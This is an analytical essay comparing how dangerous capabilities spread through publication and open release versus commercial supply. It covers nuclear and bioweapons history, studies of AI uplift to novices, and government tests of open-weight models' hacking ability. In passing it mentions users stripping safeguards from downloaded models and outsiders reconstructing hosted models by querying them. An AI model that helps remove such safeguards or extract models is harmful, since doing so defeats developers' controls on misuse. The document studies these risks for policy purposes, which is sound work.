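# How dangerous technical capabilities spread: publication and open release compared with commercial supply chains

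## What a dangerous capability consists of, and the two routes by which it spreads

Diffusion is the spread of a technical capability from those who first had it to others, whether or not anyone intends it. Some capabilities, such as making a nuclear weapon, growing a pathogen, or breaking into computer networks, are dangerous enough that governments try to slow their diffusion. Much of it still happens lawfully and in the open, by two routes. Scientists and developers publish knowledge and working software for anyone to copy, and companies sell goods and services, often through distributors and brokers. Spies and thieves also spread capabilities, and some people develop them independently.

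Many governments require companies to get a licence before exporting certain machines, materials or software, but these rules mostly do not apply to published information. In the United States, *§ 734.7 Published* in the eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations, exempts from export control unclassified technology or software made available to the public without restrictions on its further dissemination. This exemption is easy to defend when publications are texts and dangerous things are objects, but harder to defend for a computer program or a trained AI model, which a developer can post like a text and which then does work like a machine.

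### Dual use

Almost everything that spreads by either route also has innocent uses, a property usually called dual use. In *Conceptualizing dual use*, the philosopher Hähnel (2024) traces the term to export control rather than science and distinguishes four meanings. In newspapers, it tends to mean research done for humanity's benefit that could lead to disaster in the wrong hands. In much of the academic literature, it means only that something has both civilian and military uses. The European Union's 2021 regulation covers items, including software and technology, that have both civil and military uses, and also items that could help someone design, develop, produce or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or their means of delivery. The widest meaning covers anything that people can use for good or harm. Hähnel finds the legal definition the most precise, but complains that it specifies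 which items count without explaining what they have in common.

The widest meaning of "dual-use" is the most useful for comparing the two routes, because it includes non-military users such as extortion gangs. But it covers so much that it gives a regulator little help in deciding what to control. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) calls AI dual-use "in the same sense that human intelligence is", and points out that a drone delivering parcels need not differ much from one delivering explosives. To decide what to control, a regulator has to know what a capability consists of and which part of it a would-be user lacks.

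### The five components

A working capability has five components:

- **Written knowledge**: papers, manuals, formulae, blueprints.
- **Working artefacts**: things that function as they stand or once someone loads them into a machine, such as source code, the trained parameters ("weights") of an AI model, or a design file for a 3D printer.
- **Tacit knowledge**: skill that people learn by practice or from one another, and that written instructions do not capture.
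- **Materials and equipment**: anything from uranium and machine tools to laboratory supplies and computers.
- **An organisation able to use them**: people with different jobs, money to pay them, and someone to direct the work for as long as it takes.

Export law already contains some of these distinctions. The EU (2025) list of dual-use items defines "technology" as the specific information necessary for the development, production or use of goods, and divides it into technical data, such as blueprints, algorithms and manuals, and technical assistance, such as instruction, skills, training, working knowledge and consulting. Tacit knowledge falls roughly under technical assistance. The American rule on published information separates texts from artefacts in one narrow area, firearms. A file on the internet that is ready for a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine tool to produce a controlled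 firearm or its frame or receiver stays under export control even though anyone can download it, while a published book on gunsmithing does not.

A file can be more worrying than a book on the same subject because its author has built the skill into it, so the people who download it don't need to understand the technique. *Some information is too dangerous to be on the internet* (2025) takes this point from the security writer Bruce Schneier, who calls the problem "technique propagation". A phone company loses a little money if a few specialists learn how to cheat coin-operated telephones, but it has a serious problem if one of them writes a program that lets any phone owner call for free.

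Most releases fall somewhere between a book and a finished program. A diagram in the 2018 report by Brundage and colleagues arranges them by openness, with the skill needed to reproduce a result falling as openness rises. At the closed end is a vague description of what a research group achieved. Pseudocode, an outline of the program's steps in partly ordinary language, is in the middle, and source code, trained models and tutorials are at the open end. The report notes that many groups published a learning algorithm's source code but withheld the hyperparameters, the settings that make it work well. *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning* (2019) adds smaller variations, such as whether the code has comments and whether readers learn what hardware they need. It also predicts "deskilling", as ready-made bundles and how-to guides steadily reduce what a user has to know.

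The diagram is a sketch not based on data, and the accompanying text suggests that openness may have several axes. A more serious limit is that the diagram leaves out materials and organisation, although the text does mention computing power. This omission matters little for an algorithm that runs on an ordinary computer, but it would make the diagram badly misleading if applied to a weapon with rare ingredients.

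### How the routes differ

Publication means making information available to the public with no restriction on passing it on. Open release means making a working artefact available on the same terms. An open-weight model is an AI model released this way, so anyone can download its parameters, run them and modify them. A commercial supply chain consists of the makers, distributors, brokers and service providers through which goods and services reach a buyer. One such service is hosted access, in which customers use a model or tool that stays on the provider's computers.

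Four properties follow from how each route works. Goods and services need separate columns, since they behave differently on most of them.

| | Publication and open release | Sale of goods | Sale of services, including hosted access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of one more copy | Almost nothing | The cost of making and shipping another unit | Staff time or computing power for each use |
| Does the supplier see the recipient? | Rarely, and never those who get a copy second-hand | Sees the first buyer; resale can hide the final user | Sees an account, which may belong to a front or a reseller |
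| Can the supplier take it back? | No | Seldom, but can refuse spare parts, repairs and repeat orders | Can end access at once, but not erase what the customer has learned or saved |
| Components it carries | Written knowledge and working artefacts | Materials and equipment, usually with manuals | Use of an artefact without possession of it; training; sometimes the work of a whole organisation |

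Brundage and colleagues observed that attackers may find powerful computers or drones expensive, while software and scientific findings are generally much easier to get. They wrote that other researchers were reproducing many new AI algorithms within days or weeks.

Visibility matters because most trade controls depend on it. A company that wants a European export licence must tell the authorities who the end user is, where the item is going and what it is for, and keep detailed records for five years, according to EUR-Lex's *Dual use export controls*. Someone who posts a file on a public website could not give these details, because people can download it without giving a name.

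*Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (2019) describes an "access ratchet", in which access to a technology can widen but in general nobody can narrow it again. According to the paper, intervention is much harder once someone has made a capability easy to use and shown that people can gain from misusing it than while the capability exists only in theory. Developers of open AI models also have trouble knowing what there would be to recall. People interviewed for *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) stressed that others can adapt a released model to uses its makers never foresaw, which makes its later course very hard to predict or control. This is the interviewees' opinion, not a measurement, but it is consistent with what modifiable weights allow.

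Hosted access has the opposite strengths and weaknesses, and *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) lists both. The provider can watch for abuse and withdraw the service, but it may also see everything its customers type, exclude users who cannot pay or do not qualify, and become a single point of control. Brundage and colleagues made a similar case for "central access licensing", under which a provider could limit the speed of use so that large-scale attacks are not worthwhile. They also noted that some participants in the workshop behind their report considered concentrated power the biggest threat from AI.

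Tacit knowledge, the last row of the table, is overlooked most often. It is hard to convey in published text, but a hired consultant or a training course can convey it well, so European law counts both as technical assistance. Even so, Hähnel thinks that tacit knowledge crosses borders with few barriers and escapes almost any form of control, which is unsurprising because people carry it in their heads.

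### Who receives it

How useful a release is to someone depends on which components they already have. States usually have money and organisation but may lack one material or practical skill. Organised groups, such as criminal gangs and armed movements, can divide up work and buy things, though seldom on the scale of a state. Individuals start with very little, so they gain most from an artefact that needs no skill and least from a scientific paper. Releases also reach defenders, such as people who maintain software, secure hospital networks or develop vaccines, who often need the same knowledge as attackers.

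Commey builds a mathematical model of AI release around a similar division into sophisticated adversaries, opportunists and a scattered population of defenders. Sophisticated adversaries have substitutes, meaning other ways to obtain a comparable capability. They may steal a model's weights, buy access through an intermediary, turn to a comparable foreign release, or use distillation, which is training their own model on the outputs of someone else's. Opportunists have hardly any of these options, so an open release gives them almost the full benefit. Many defenders also lack substitutes, so withholding a model can delay them more than the adversaries it was aimed at. Whether it does depends on how quickly each population finds a substitute, and the model does not estimate how often this happens. Commey adds that release may still be the worse choice once opportunistic misuse and irreversible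 losses are counted.

This develops an idea from *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020). The paper argues that publication helps attackers little if they would probably have acquired the knowledge anyway, which it calls counterfactual possession, or if using the knowledge takes a large investment in resources and complementary skills. The benefit of publishing depends on whether a good defence exists for people to adopt once they know of the danger.

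### Two capabilities taken apart

Suppose someone publishes a working program that exploits a known flaw in widely used software, with a note explaining how it works. The note is written knowledge and the program is an artefact. The program already contains much of the tacit skill, and the equipment needed is a computer with an internet connection, which nearly everyone has. Someone content to break into any machine whose owner has not installed the fix needs little else.

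Machines with known but unfixed flaws are common. *Building a Cyber Force Is Even Harder Than You Thought* (Smeets, 2022) reports that vendors took an average of 150 days to fix flaws in the systems that supervise industrial plant, and customers then took more time to install the fixes. In December 2016, the Russian state-backed group Sandworm used a known vulnerability in protective relays during its attack on a Ukrainian electricity substation.

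Sandworm, however, was an organisation with much more than downloaded code, and most of Smeets's article is about what else such an organisation needs. He divides a state's offensive cyber capability into people, exploits, tools, infrastructure and organisational structure, and ranks people first. A military operation against a chosen target needs developers, testers, linguists, lawyers, and analysts who know how the target network's staff will react. It also needs servers. The Russian group Fancy Bear spent more than $95,000 on infrastructure for its operations around the 2016 US presidential election. One more published exploit is useful to such an organisation but not essential. Smeets was writing in 2022 about states, and an operation may already need fewer kinds of staff than he lists, since Brundage and colleagues expected AI to take over much of the skilled labour in cyberattacks.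 If it does, an artefact will do some of the work that now requires an organisation's staff.

The nuclear case is almost the reverse. On 12 August 1945, days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US government released the Smyth Report, its official account of how it had developed the atomic bomb. According to the Nuclear Museum, the report described the secret laboratories and production sites and explained the basic physics of fission and the chain reaction. Although this was a striking publication of dangerous knowledge, it supplied only one of the five components of the capability.

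Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* gives some idea of what remained. By the end of 1945 the United States had spent about $1,188 million at Oak Ridge and $390 million at Hanford, the sites that produced enriched uranium and plutonium. Los Alamos, where physicists designed the bomb, cost $74 million, so the two production sites together cost about 21 times as much as the design laboratory. Spending is only a rough guide to difficulty, and a second country can skip some of the first one's dead ends, perhaps partly because it has read the first one's report. But it still has to build the plants, find people who can run them, and pay for both over several years. The enriched uranium or plutonium was the bottleneck, the component that takes longest to obtain and so sets the pace, and a reader of the Smyth Report was not much closer to having any.

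### Where the division blurs

The two routes are better distinguished by whether the supplier can choose, recipient by recipient, who gets the capability than by whether money changes hands. The American definition of "published" includes subscriptions that anyone may buy, so an expensive journal is still a publication. A company may also give a model away, perhaps to win customers for its other products, and the weights are then as easy to copy and as impossible to recall as if a university had posted them. By contrast, a researcher who e-mails a controlled design to one colleague abroad has chosen the recipient, and so is closer to a trader than to an author. In EUR-Lex's summary of the European rules, "exporter" likewise includes researchers and covers electronic transmission.

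Some capabilities depend on both routes at once. A cloud firm can run an open-weight model on its own machines and charge for access. The firm can see its customers and cut them off, but a customer who loses the account can download the same weights for free and run them elsewhere if he can get the hardware, which comes through a commercial supply chain. For the largest models, getting the hardware is a real constraint. Commey treats Kimi K3, a recent open-weight model that takes a great deal of computing power, as a case in which users have effective access only once they have both the weights and the other resources needed to use it.

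Hosted access can also turn into possession. Brundage and colleagues warned in 2018 that an outsider may be able to reconstruct a hosted model by systematically sending it inputs and recording the outputs. The provider cannot then recall the copy by closing the outsider's account.

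## How published research spreads a capability

Anyone can copy a scientific paper for almost nothing, but repeating the work it describes may take years and a well-equipped laboratory. Some of the capability is lost at every step between the original research and its use by others. The original researchers write down only part of what they did. A reader has to come across the paper, understand it and see what it could be used for. Someone then has to repeat the work with different equipment, materials and people, and a weapon must also work outside the laboratory.

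Researchers leave a lot out when they write, usually without meaning to. Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016), in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*, review a book on biological weapons programmes by Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University, who calls written documents "incomplete reservoirs of knowledge". She points out that laboratories adapt the standard procedures they receive and rarely record the changes. One of her examples is a disputed eight-page paper on H5N1 bird flu, which followed ten years of preparation and four years of experiments. A second team would probably need much less than fourteen years, since it would know that the result was possible, but it would have to relearn a lot of practical knowledge that doesn't fit in a paper of that length.

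Readers may understand a paper and still be unable to reproduce the work it describes. Dennis (2013), in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, gives the example of the cyclotron, an early particle accelerator. Its inventor's group at Berkeley published many papers about it, but other laboratories often could not build one until they hired one of his students.

### The Nth Country Experiment

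The most direct test of how much open literature can help a weapons programme took place at the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in Livermore, California, which designed nuclear weapons for the US government. American officials expected more countries to seek the bomb and called the next, unknown one the "Nth country". In the spring of 1964 the laboratory asked two physicists, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a nuclear weapon without any secret information. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966. All three had recent doctorates and, according to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*, the laboratory picked them because they knew nothing about nuclear weapons.

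The National Security Archive (2025) has published the surviving reports, heavily redacted by government censors. The physicists could use only open publications and unclassified computing and technical help. They had to communicate with the supervising committee in writing, so that nobody's facial expression could give away an answer. The censors removed the bibliography, so only hints remain of what the physicists read: a 1960 National Planning Association report on the spread of nuclear weapons, unclassified reports in the Livermore library, and the large literature published since 1945 on explosives, shock waves, nuclear physics and reactors. Unlike the Manhattan Project physicists, they also knew from the start that a bomb was possible.

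By the end of 1966, after about three person-years of work, they had a final design for a plutonium bomb. It was too big for a missile but would have fitted in an aircraft or a truck. James Frank, the experienced weapons designer who edited the experiment's report, told them that its yield would have been of the same order as the Hiroshima bomb's. They had chosen plutonium partly because it was the more interesting problem, and said they could have finished a uranium design much sooner. Two Livermore reviewers said that a real government might care less about scientific interest and more about speed.

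The exercise left out the fissile material and the factories. An appendix to the report estimated that plants to make the plutonium would cost $60 million to build and about $10 million a year to run, with several hundred employees. Two or three people could do the design but not the production, and the Manhattan Project's costs were just as heavily weighted toward production. Frank also suggested that not just any three physicists would have succeeded, and said that these three ranked in the top quarter of American physics PhDs.

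The experiment is good evidence that able people could produce a credible design from open texts, because the laboratory took care to keep other help out. It is weaker evidence that they could have made a bomb, because nobody built the device and experts judged the design only on paper.

### Why blueprints were not enough

Frank did not think people could easily learn bomb-making from documents. He said stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but most technical people would expect understanding to be much harder to transfer. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) drew on the history of nuclear programmes and interviews with designers to conclude that much of the necessary knowledge exists only in people. If the designers died without training successors, a later generation would have to reinvent the bomb to some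 extent, even if it had the old documents.

The newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* describes two attempts to copy the American plutonium bomb. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who spied for the Soviet Union, handed over a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the bomb. The Soviet designers had excellent physicists and Stalin's full support, but they took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Britain had sent scientists to Los Alamos, but its copy also took longer than the original and differed from it.

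These comparisons do not isolate tacit knowledge. The Soviet Union also had to build a plutonium industry in a country that the war had wrecked, which could account for much of the delay. Livermore's early history is a better test, because the United States already had the industry. Dennis writes that when the laboratory opened in 1952, its staff had access to all the written knowledge at Los Alamos. Their first two test devices fizzled, and one failed to knock down the tower it stood on. This case does not isolate tacit knowledge either, because the designers were trying new materials and techniques rather than repeating a proven design.

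Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge will probably make a programme fail more often at first, cost more and take longer, but is unlikely to stop it. China reportedly gave Pakistan bomb blueprints and enough enriched uranium for two weapons in 1982, but he thinks this did little to speed up Pakistan's own bomb. MacKenzie and Spinardi likewise accept that people prepared to take short cuts might put together a crude device fairly quickly. The history mainly concerns work that the Nth Country Experiment assumed away, so it does not contradict the experiment. Neither shows how much practice a crude weapon would need.

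Skills also do not stay tacit forever. Dennis describes how the polymerase chain reaction, a standard way of copying DNA, at first worked only in laboratories that had a technician with "golden hands". Manufacturers later built much of that skill into machines, which laboratories now buy and train their staff to run. Commercial supply chains therefore provide much of what a newcomer once had to learn from another person. Buying the equipment is not always enough, however. MacKenzie and Spinardi note that Iraq was good at acquiring nuclear equipment but still needed time to learn to operate it.

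### The Soviet bioweapons programme

On Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's account, text should be even less sufficient in biology, because living organisms change and react to handling in ways that metals do not. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2012), she argues that a programme can gather all the relevant information and expertise and still fail, because success depends on how it organises and manages the work. Her main evidence comes from the American and Soviet programmes, and she interviewed scientists from both for a later book of the same name.

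The Soviet bioweapons programme had more money and better facilities than the American one, but secrecy badly hampered it. According to the findings summarised in *Exploiting the Challenges to Bioweapons Development* (Nolan, 2016), scientists worked in isolated groups with little chance to talk to others, sometimes even within their own laboratory, while KGB officers reported on their progress. Some felt pressed to falsify results, and some followed orders they knew would lead nowhere. Work went better on the few occasions when the government let people talk more freely. Eden and colleagues recount that both superpowers also suffered long delays and repeated failures when they moved development or production between sites, even though the same government ran the old and new sites.

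The staff of a secret programme can read all the published research and still be unable to use it, because secrecy prevents the conversations that would help them apply it. The smaller programmes that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley studied, including that of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, had the same problem and fewer resources.

Jacques Hymans, a political scientist who contributed to the roundtable, admires the book but sees a serious gap in it, which is that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley never defines what counts as a successful biological weapon. Hymans says the anthrax that leaked from a Soviet plant at Sverdlovsk in 1979 might have killed tens of thousands of people if the wind had blown towards the town. Yet by Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's account, large-scale testing of the Soviet anthrax weapon began only in the late 1980s. Hymans also asks how such a badly run programme achieved anything at all. His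 first objection is more damaging here, because the Soviet record shows how hard it was to make weapons that met military requirements, and a group that only wants to kill people would not have to meet them.

### Disputed papers in the life sciences

Most of the argument about dangerous publications in biology has been about a few papers. In 2001 Australian scientists reported that they had unexpectedly made a more dangerous strain of mousepox. In 2005 American researchers reported reconstructing the influenza virus behind the 1918 pandemic. In 2012 two teams reported that they had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could pass between mammals, and in 2018 a Canadian team described making horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from synthetic DNA.

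These papers added different things. The mousepox paper was mainly a warning, since few readers would have predicted the result. The influenza work made a virus that no longer circulated available to scientists again and, in principle, to others. The H5N1 experiments showed that what had been suspected about bird flu was possible. The horsepox work was less novel, because another group had synthesised poliovirus in 2002, but the Canadian team showed that the general approach also worked for a much larger virus. Critics could object to each paper even if no novice could follow it, because a skilled reader learned that an outcome was attainable, much as the Livermore physicists gained from knowing that a bomb could work.

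No publicly known attack appears to trace back to any of the four. Egert, writing in the same roundtable before the horsepox paper appeared, went further and said that no legitimate research had put a devastating attack within reach of "one rogue microbiologist". The absence of attacks is somewhat reassuring, but such attacks are rare for many reasons, and a state programme that learned something from a paper would probably not admit it. The National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017) describes the difficulty as uncertainty in the strict sense, meaning that people deciding whether to publish can name the outcome they fear but cannot assign it a probability.

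Publicity may also spread the desire for a weapon. According to Egert, Ayman al-Zawahiri, then al-Qaeda's deputy leader, wrote that his organisation became interested in biological weapons because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. Peer reviewers and journal editors can do little about this kind of spread, which comes from speeches and newspapers.

*Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* was the subject of a dispute in 2022. In it, Urbina and colleagues, who worked for a small American drug-discovery company, described setting their molecule-designing software to seek out toxicity instead of avoiding it. In less than six hours, the software proposed about 40,000 molecules that it scored as highly toxic, including some known chemical weapons. These were predictions; the researchers made none of the new molecules and did not check whether anyone could make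 them. The known weapons on the list suggest that the software was searching in the right area, but they add nothing for a would-be attacker, who could already find their names in a treaty. The study showed that ideas for toxic compounds are easy to generate, but it did not examine how hard it would be to make, handle or deliver one.

### Screening 50,000 preprints

In *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how common worrying material is in ordinary research, which famous papers can't show. They collected the titles and abstracts of 52,713 papers from 2024 and 2025 on bioRxiv, a website where biologists post papers before peer review. Filtering these by keywords drawn from American and international oversight lists left 2,361 papers, or 4.5%. They then had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model, score the newest 1,000 of these three times each, from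 0 to 5 on 17 criteria, such as whether the work might make a pathogen more dangerous. They flagged a paper if its average score reached 3 on any criterion.

The model flagged 232 of the newest thousand filtered papers, or 23.2%. This rate applies to the filtered sample, not to biology preprints in general. If the other filtered papers were flagged at the same rate, the total would be around 550, or about 1% of the original collection.

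Even that figure depends heavily on the model doing the scoring. Agreement between the three runs ranged from 0.33 to 0.80 depending on the criterion, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Only eight of the 17 criteria reached 0.67, the usual minimum for tentative conclusions. Agreement was lowest for routes of synthesis and details of weaponisation, where a biosecurity reviewer would most want a reliable answer. A second model, gpt-oss-120b, gave the same papers an average score of 0.19 across all criteria, compared with 1.16 from GPT-4.1. Only a large-scale check by human experts could show which model was more accurate. The study also uses different names for some criteria in different places, so it is not always clear what the model was scoring.

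As a control, the researchers scored 500 biology papers that the keyword filter had rejected, and these averaged only 0.02. So a language model can tell papers about dangerous pathogens from papers on other subjects, which is much easier than telling a dangerous paper from a harmless one on the same subject. Abstracts also leave out the detailed methods. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that they mapped what information is available, not whether anyone can use it, but they worry that language models could explain it to people with little training.

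### Whether AI supplies the missing skill

AI helps novices a great deal with biology tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports an experiment in which novices with access to language models reached over 17% accuracy on biology questions and coding tasks, compared with about 5% for a group with ordinary internet access. However, the two groups scored about the same on one test of long written answers on virology.

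Ben Ouagrham-Gormley doubted that such help would carry over to laboratory work. According to a podcast summary by George Mason University (2024), she thinks new tools, including AI, create new problems that take new expertise to solve. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested the question in a physical experiment, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. Both groups could use the internet, but only one could also use language models, which were the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the filters that companies use to block dangerous biology questions.

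The participants worked alone for eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory on five tasks that together model the making of a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody gave them a procedure or told them which materials to use. The main measure was whether a participant finished the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%).

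So few people succeeded in either group that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with language models greatly reducing the success rate or more than doubling it. Other measures lean towards a modest benefit. People with language models did better on four of the five individual tasks, and they were more likely to complete each of 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. In a statistical model fitted afterwards to all the tasks together, the estimated success rate on a typical task was about 1.4 times as high with language models, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

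Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single language model. They may have needed to see someone doing the work. The models gave good step-by-step instructions for routine procedures but often got genetic sequences and reagents wrong. Users' belief that the models were helping them fell between the second and eighth weeks.

Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real novice would have to obtain, and barred participants from asking other people for help. The models they tested are also more than a year old. A newer model that made fewer mistakes with sequences and reagents would remove one of the obstacles the trial found, so the result is a baseline for mid-2025 and only weak evidence about the limits of AI help. The trial shows that a model's high score on a written biology test poorly predicts what a beginner can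 do at the bench with its help.

### Published AI methods

AI research is comparatively easy to replicate from a paper, since experiments run on computers and researchers often publish their code. Large models are harder to replicate because they are expensive to train. In *Understanding the Diffusion of Large Language Models*, Cottier (2022) traced how other organisations built models comparable to GPT-3, which OpenAI described in a paper in May 2020 without releasing its weights. He found that the main obstacle was the cost of computing power, followed by a shortage of engineers able to manage training on that scale. Meta's OPT-175B, built to match GPT-3, appeared in May 2022, two years after the GPT-3 paper.

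Cost becomes less of an obstacle over time. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives a simple model of this. An actor spends an amount of money *i* on computing for training. Hardware determines how many calculations the money buys, *b* = *f*h(*i*), and algorithms determine the performance those calculations produce, *p* = *f*a(*b*). Performance is therefore *p* = *f*a(*f*h(*i*)). Both functions rise over time as chips get cheaper and algorithms get better. Each year, a given level of performance therefore takes less money to reach (the access effect), and a given sum buys more performance (the performance effect).

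The access effect lets followers reach a capability as its cost falls. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Better algorithms halved the computing needed for that task about every nine months, while the computing power a dollar could buy doubled about every two years. Together these trends would halve the cost roughly every six and a half months. If the cost of a capability halves every *h* months, an actor with 1/*R* of the leader's budget reaches it *h* × log₂ *R* months after the leader. At that rate, a laboratory with a tenth of the budget would be about 22 months behind, and a group with a thousandth about five and a half years. These lags assume fixed budgets and come from image recognition, so they are only a rough guide for other kinds of AI. They do fit the paper's example of GPT-3, which cost at least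 $4.6 million to train in 2020 and which the company Mosaic claimed to match two years later for a tenth of the price.

The improvements that let a small laboratory reproduce last year's model also let a large one build a better model. This performance effect keeps the leaders ahead, and they usually widen the gap by spending more. Pilz and colleagues conclude that dangerous capabilities will mostly appear first in the models of a few big spenders and reach others later, and that governments and companies can use the delay to prepare defences.

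A leader's advantage protects people better for some capabilities than for others. A better model may find software flaws before attackers with a weaker one can exploit them, but Pilz and colleagues warn that in biology even a much better model might not find a cure for something that a weaker one helped to design. The time before others catch up can also be short. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth of the computing used for GPT-3, and a specialised model that needs so little computing is within reach of far more actors from the start.

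The model is conceptual. It assumes that every actor has the same access to new algorithms, which Pilz and colleagues recognise is no longer realistic. OpenAI published details of the architecture, data and algorithms behind GPT-2 in 2019, but almost nothing of the kind for GPT-4 in 2023. Competition and fear of misuse gave companies reasons to stop publishing. Pilz and colleagues thought that by then efficiency improvements were spreading mainly through employees who moved between companies.

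## How open release of AI models spreads a capability

Meta had to train its own model to match GPT-3 because OpenAI had published only a paper. An open release removes that step, since people can download the model itself. On 16 June 2026 the Beijing company Z.ai released the weights of its model GLM-5.2. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, downloaded them from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and loaded them on its own cloud servers without needing Z.ai's service. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is dated 8 July, three weeks after the release. Downloading a model doesn't teach people how to train the next one, so open release spreads the use of a capability much faster than the skill needed to build it.

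After releasing a model openly, a developer can't monitor or withdraw it as a provider of hosted access can. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute in July 2026, adds that the developer also can't repair safeguards that turn out to be weak. The developer therefore has to take any precautions before uploading the weights. In August, Z.ai said it would hold back the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the controls. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company chose to delay the release because the model was so capable at finding and exploiting security flaws.

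### From upload to use

Once a model's weights are on a public site, people can copy them to servers in other countries, and deleting the original then achieves little. Running the weights is harder than downloading them, because they have to fit into the memory of specialised chips. Almost no one with only a desktop computer can run the largest models.

Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI launched in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Forkast reports that its weights take up 1.4 terabytes. Nvidia's data-centre chip, the H200, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a user would need ten of them just to hold the weights and more to run the model. GLM-5.2 is smaller, at about 750 billion parameters, but CAISI still ran it on H200s and newer data-centre chips. CAISI used a compressed version that halves the memory needed by storing each parameter in 8 bits instead of 16. It reproduced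 two of Z.ai's published test results to check that the compression had not significantly harmed performance.

People without such machines can rent them or pay a company that already hosts the model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, lists versions of Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM models hosted by two such companies, Fireworks and Together. Their customers don't need their own chips or any skill in running large models. The model's developer generally can't see who these customers are.

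A smaller model may also be enough. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards match the best available models within a year. On that estimate, a person with a good home computer would wait up to a year to run a model as capable as the current best.

Users can also change the models they download. They can train a model further on examples from their own field, connect it to other software, remove the developer's safeguards, and publish the result for others to change again. If the developer later corrects a fault, nobody has to install the new version, and modified copies already in circulation keep the fault. TechInformed reports that Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights under a custom licence that lets third parties run the model on their own infrastructure, but criminals are less likely than companies to comply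 with licence terms.

### How far open models trail on hacking

In AISI's tests since 2023, the models best at hacking have always been closed, meaning the developer keeps the weights private. Defenders can therefore use the time it takes open models to catch up, which is similar to the delay Pilz and colleagues described.

To measure the lag, AISI tested GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, in two ways. It first gave them 70 narrow tasks in areas such as finding software flaws, breaking into web applications and cryptography. Eighteen need a technical background but little knowledge of security. Of the rest, 25 suit people with one to three years' experience in security, 19 suit people with three to ten years, and eight suit experts with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads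 and writes) per attempt.

At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, the strongest closed models of four months earlier. V4-Pro was comparable to Opus 4.5, which was five months older. The result at the top level is less certain than the others because there were only eight expert tasks.

The other test, "The Last Ones", simulated an attack on a corporate network. It has 32 steps spread over about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to finish it. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier. It matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. V4-Pro did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best models at hacking. On this test, V4-Pro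 therefore trailed the best models by more than AISI's headline figure of four to seven months.

AISI had earlier put the lag at six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. It concludes that the lag has shortened, which is probably right. However, the two ranges overlap, and outsiders have only AISI's summary of the earlier tests, which were internal.

The open models were also cheaper. A full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. V4-Pro's price overstates the saving, since the model did not get as far. A fairer comparison uses only tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. On these, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task against $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and V4-Pro cost 28 cents against $12.50 for Opus 4.5. AISI calculated these figures from the developers' advertised prices but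 ran the open models elsewhere, so the real costs may differ.

AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models and thinks it may have slightly underestimated them. It has fewer network simulations than narrow tasks, so it treats the simulations as weaker evidence. When a model stalls in a simulation, AISI can't tell whether the model lacked the technical skill for that step or lost track of a long plan. The simulated networks have no staff defending them, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model that gets through one might fail against a well-defended company. AISI tested only cyber capabilities and warns against applying its figures to other fields.

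### The Kimi K3 result

AISI had promised to test Kimi K3 too. It did so with CAISI, and they published their first findings in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, when only Moonshot's hosted version was available. The model reached step 17 of the simulated attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most capable American models. It finished the attack in one of its ten runs, while the best closed models finished it in six and seven out of ten.

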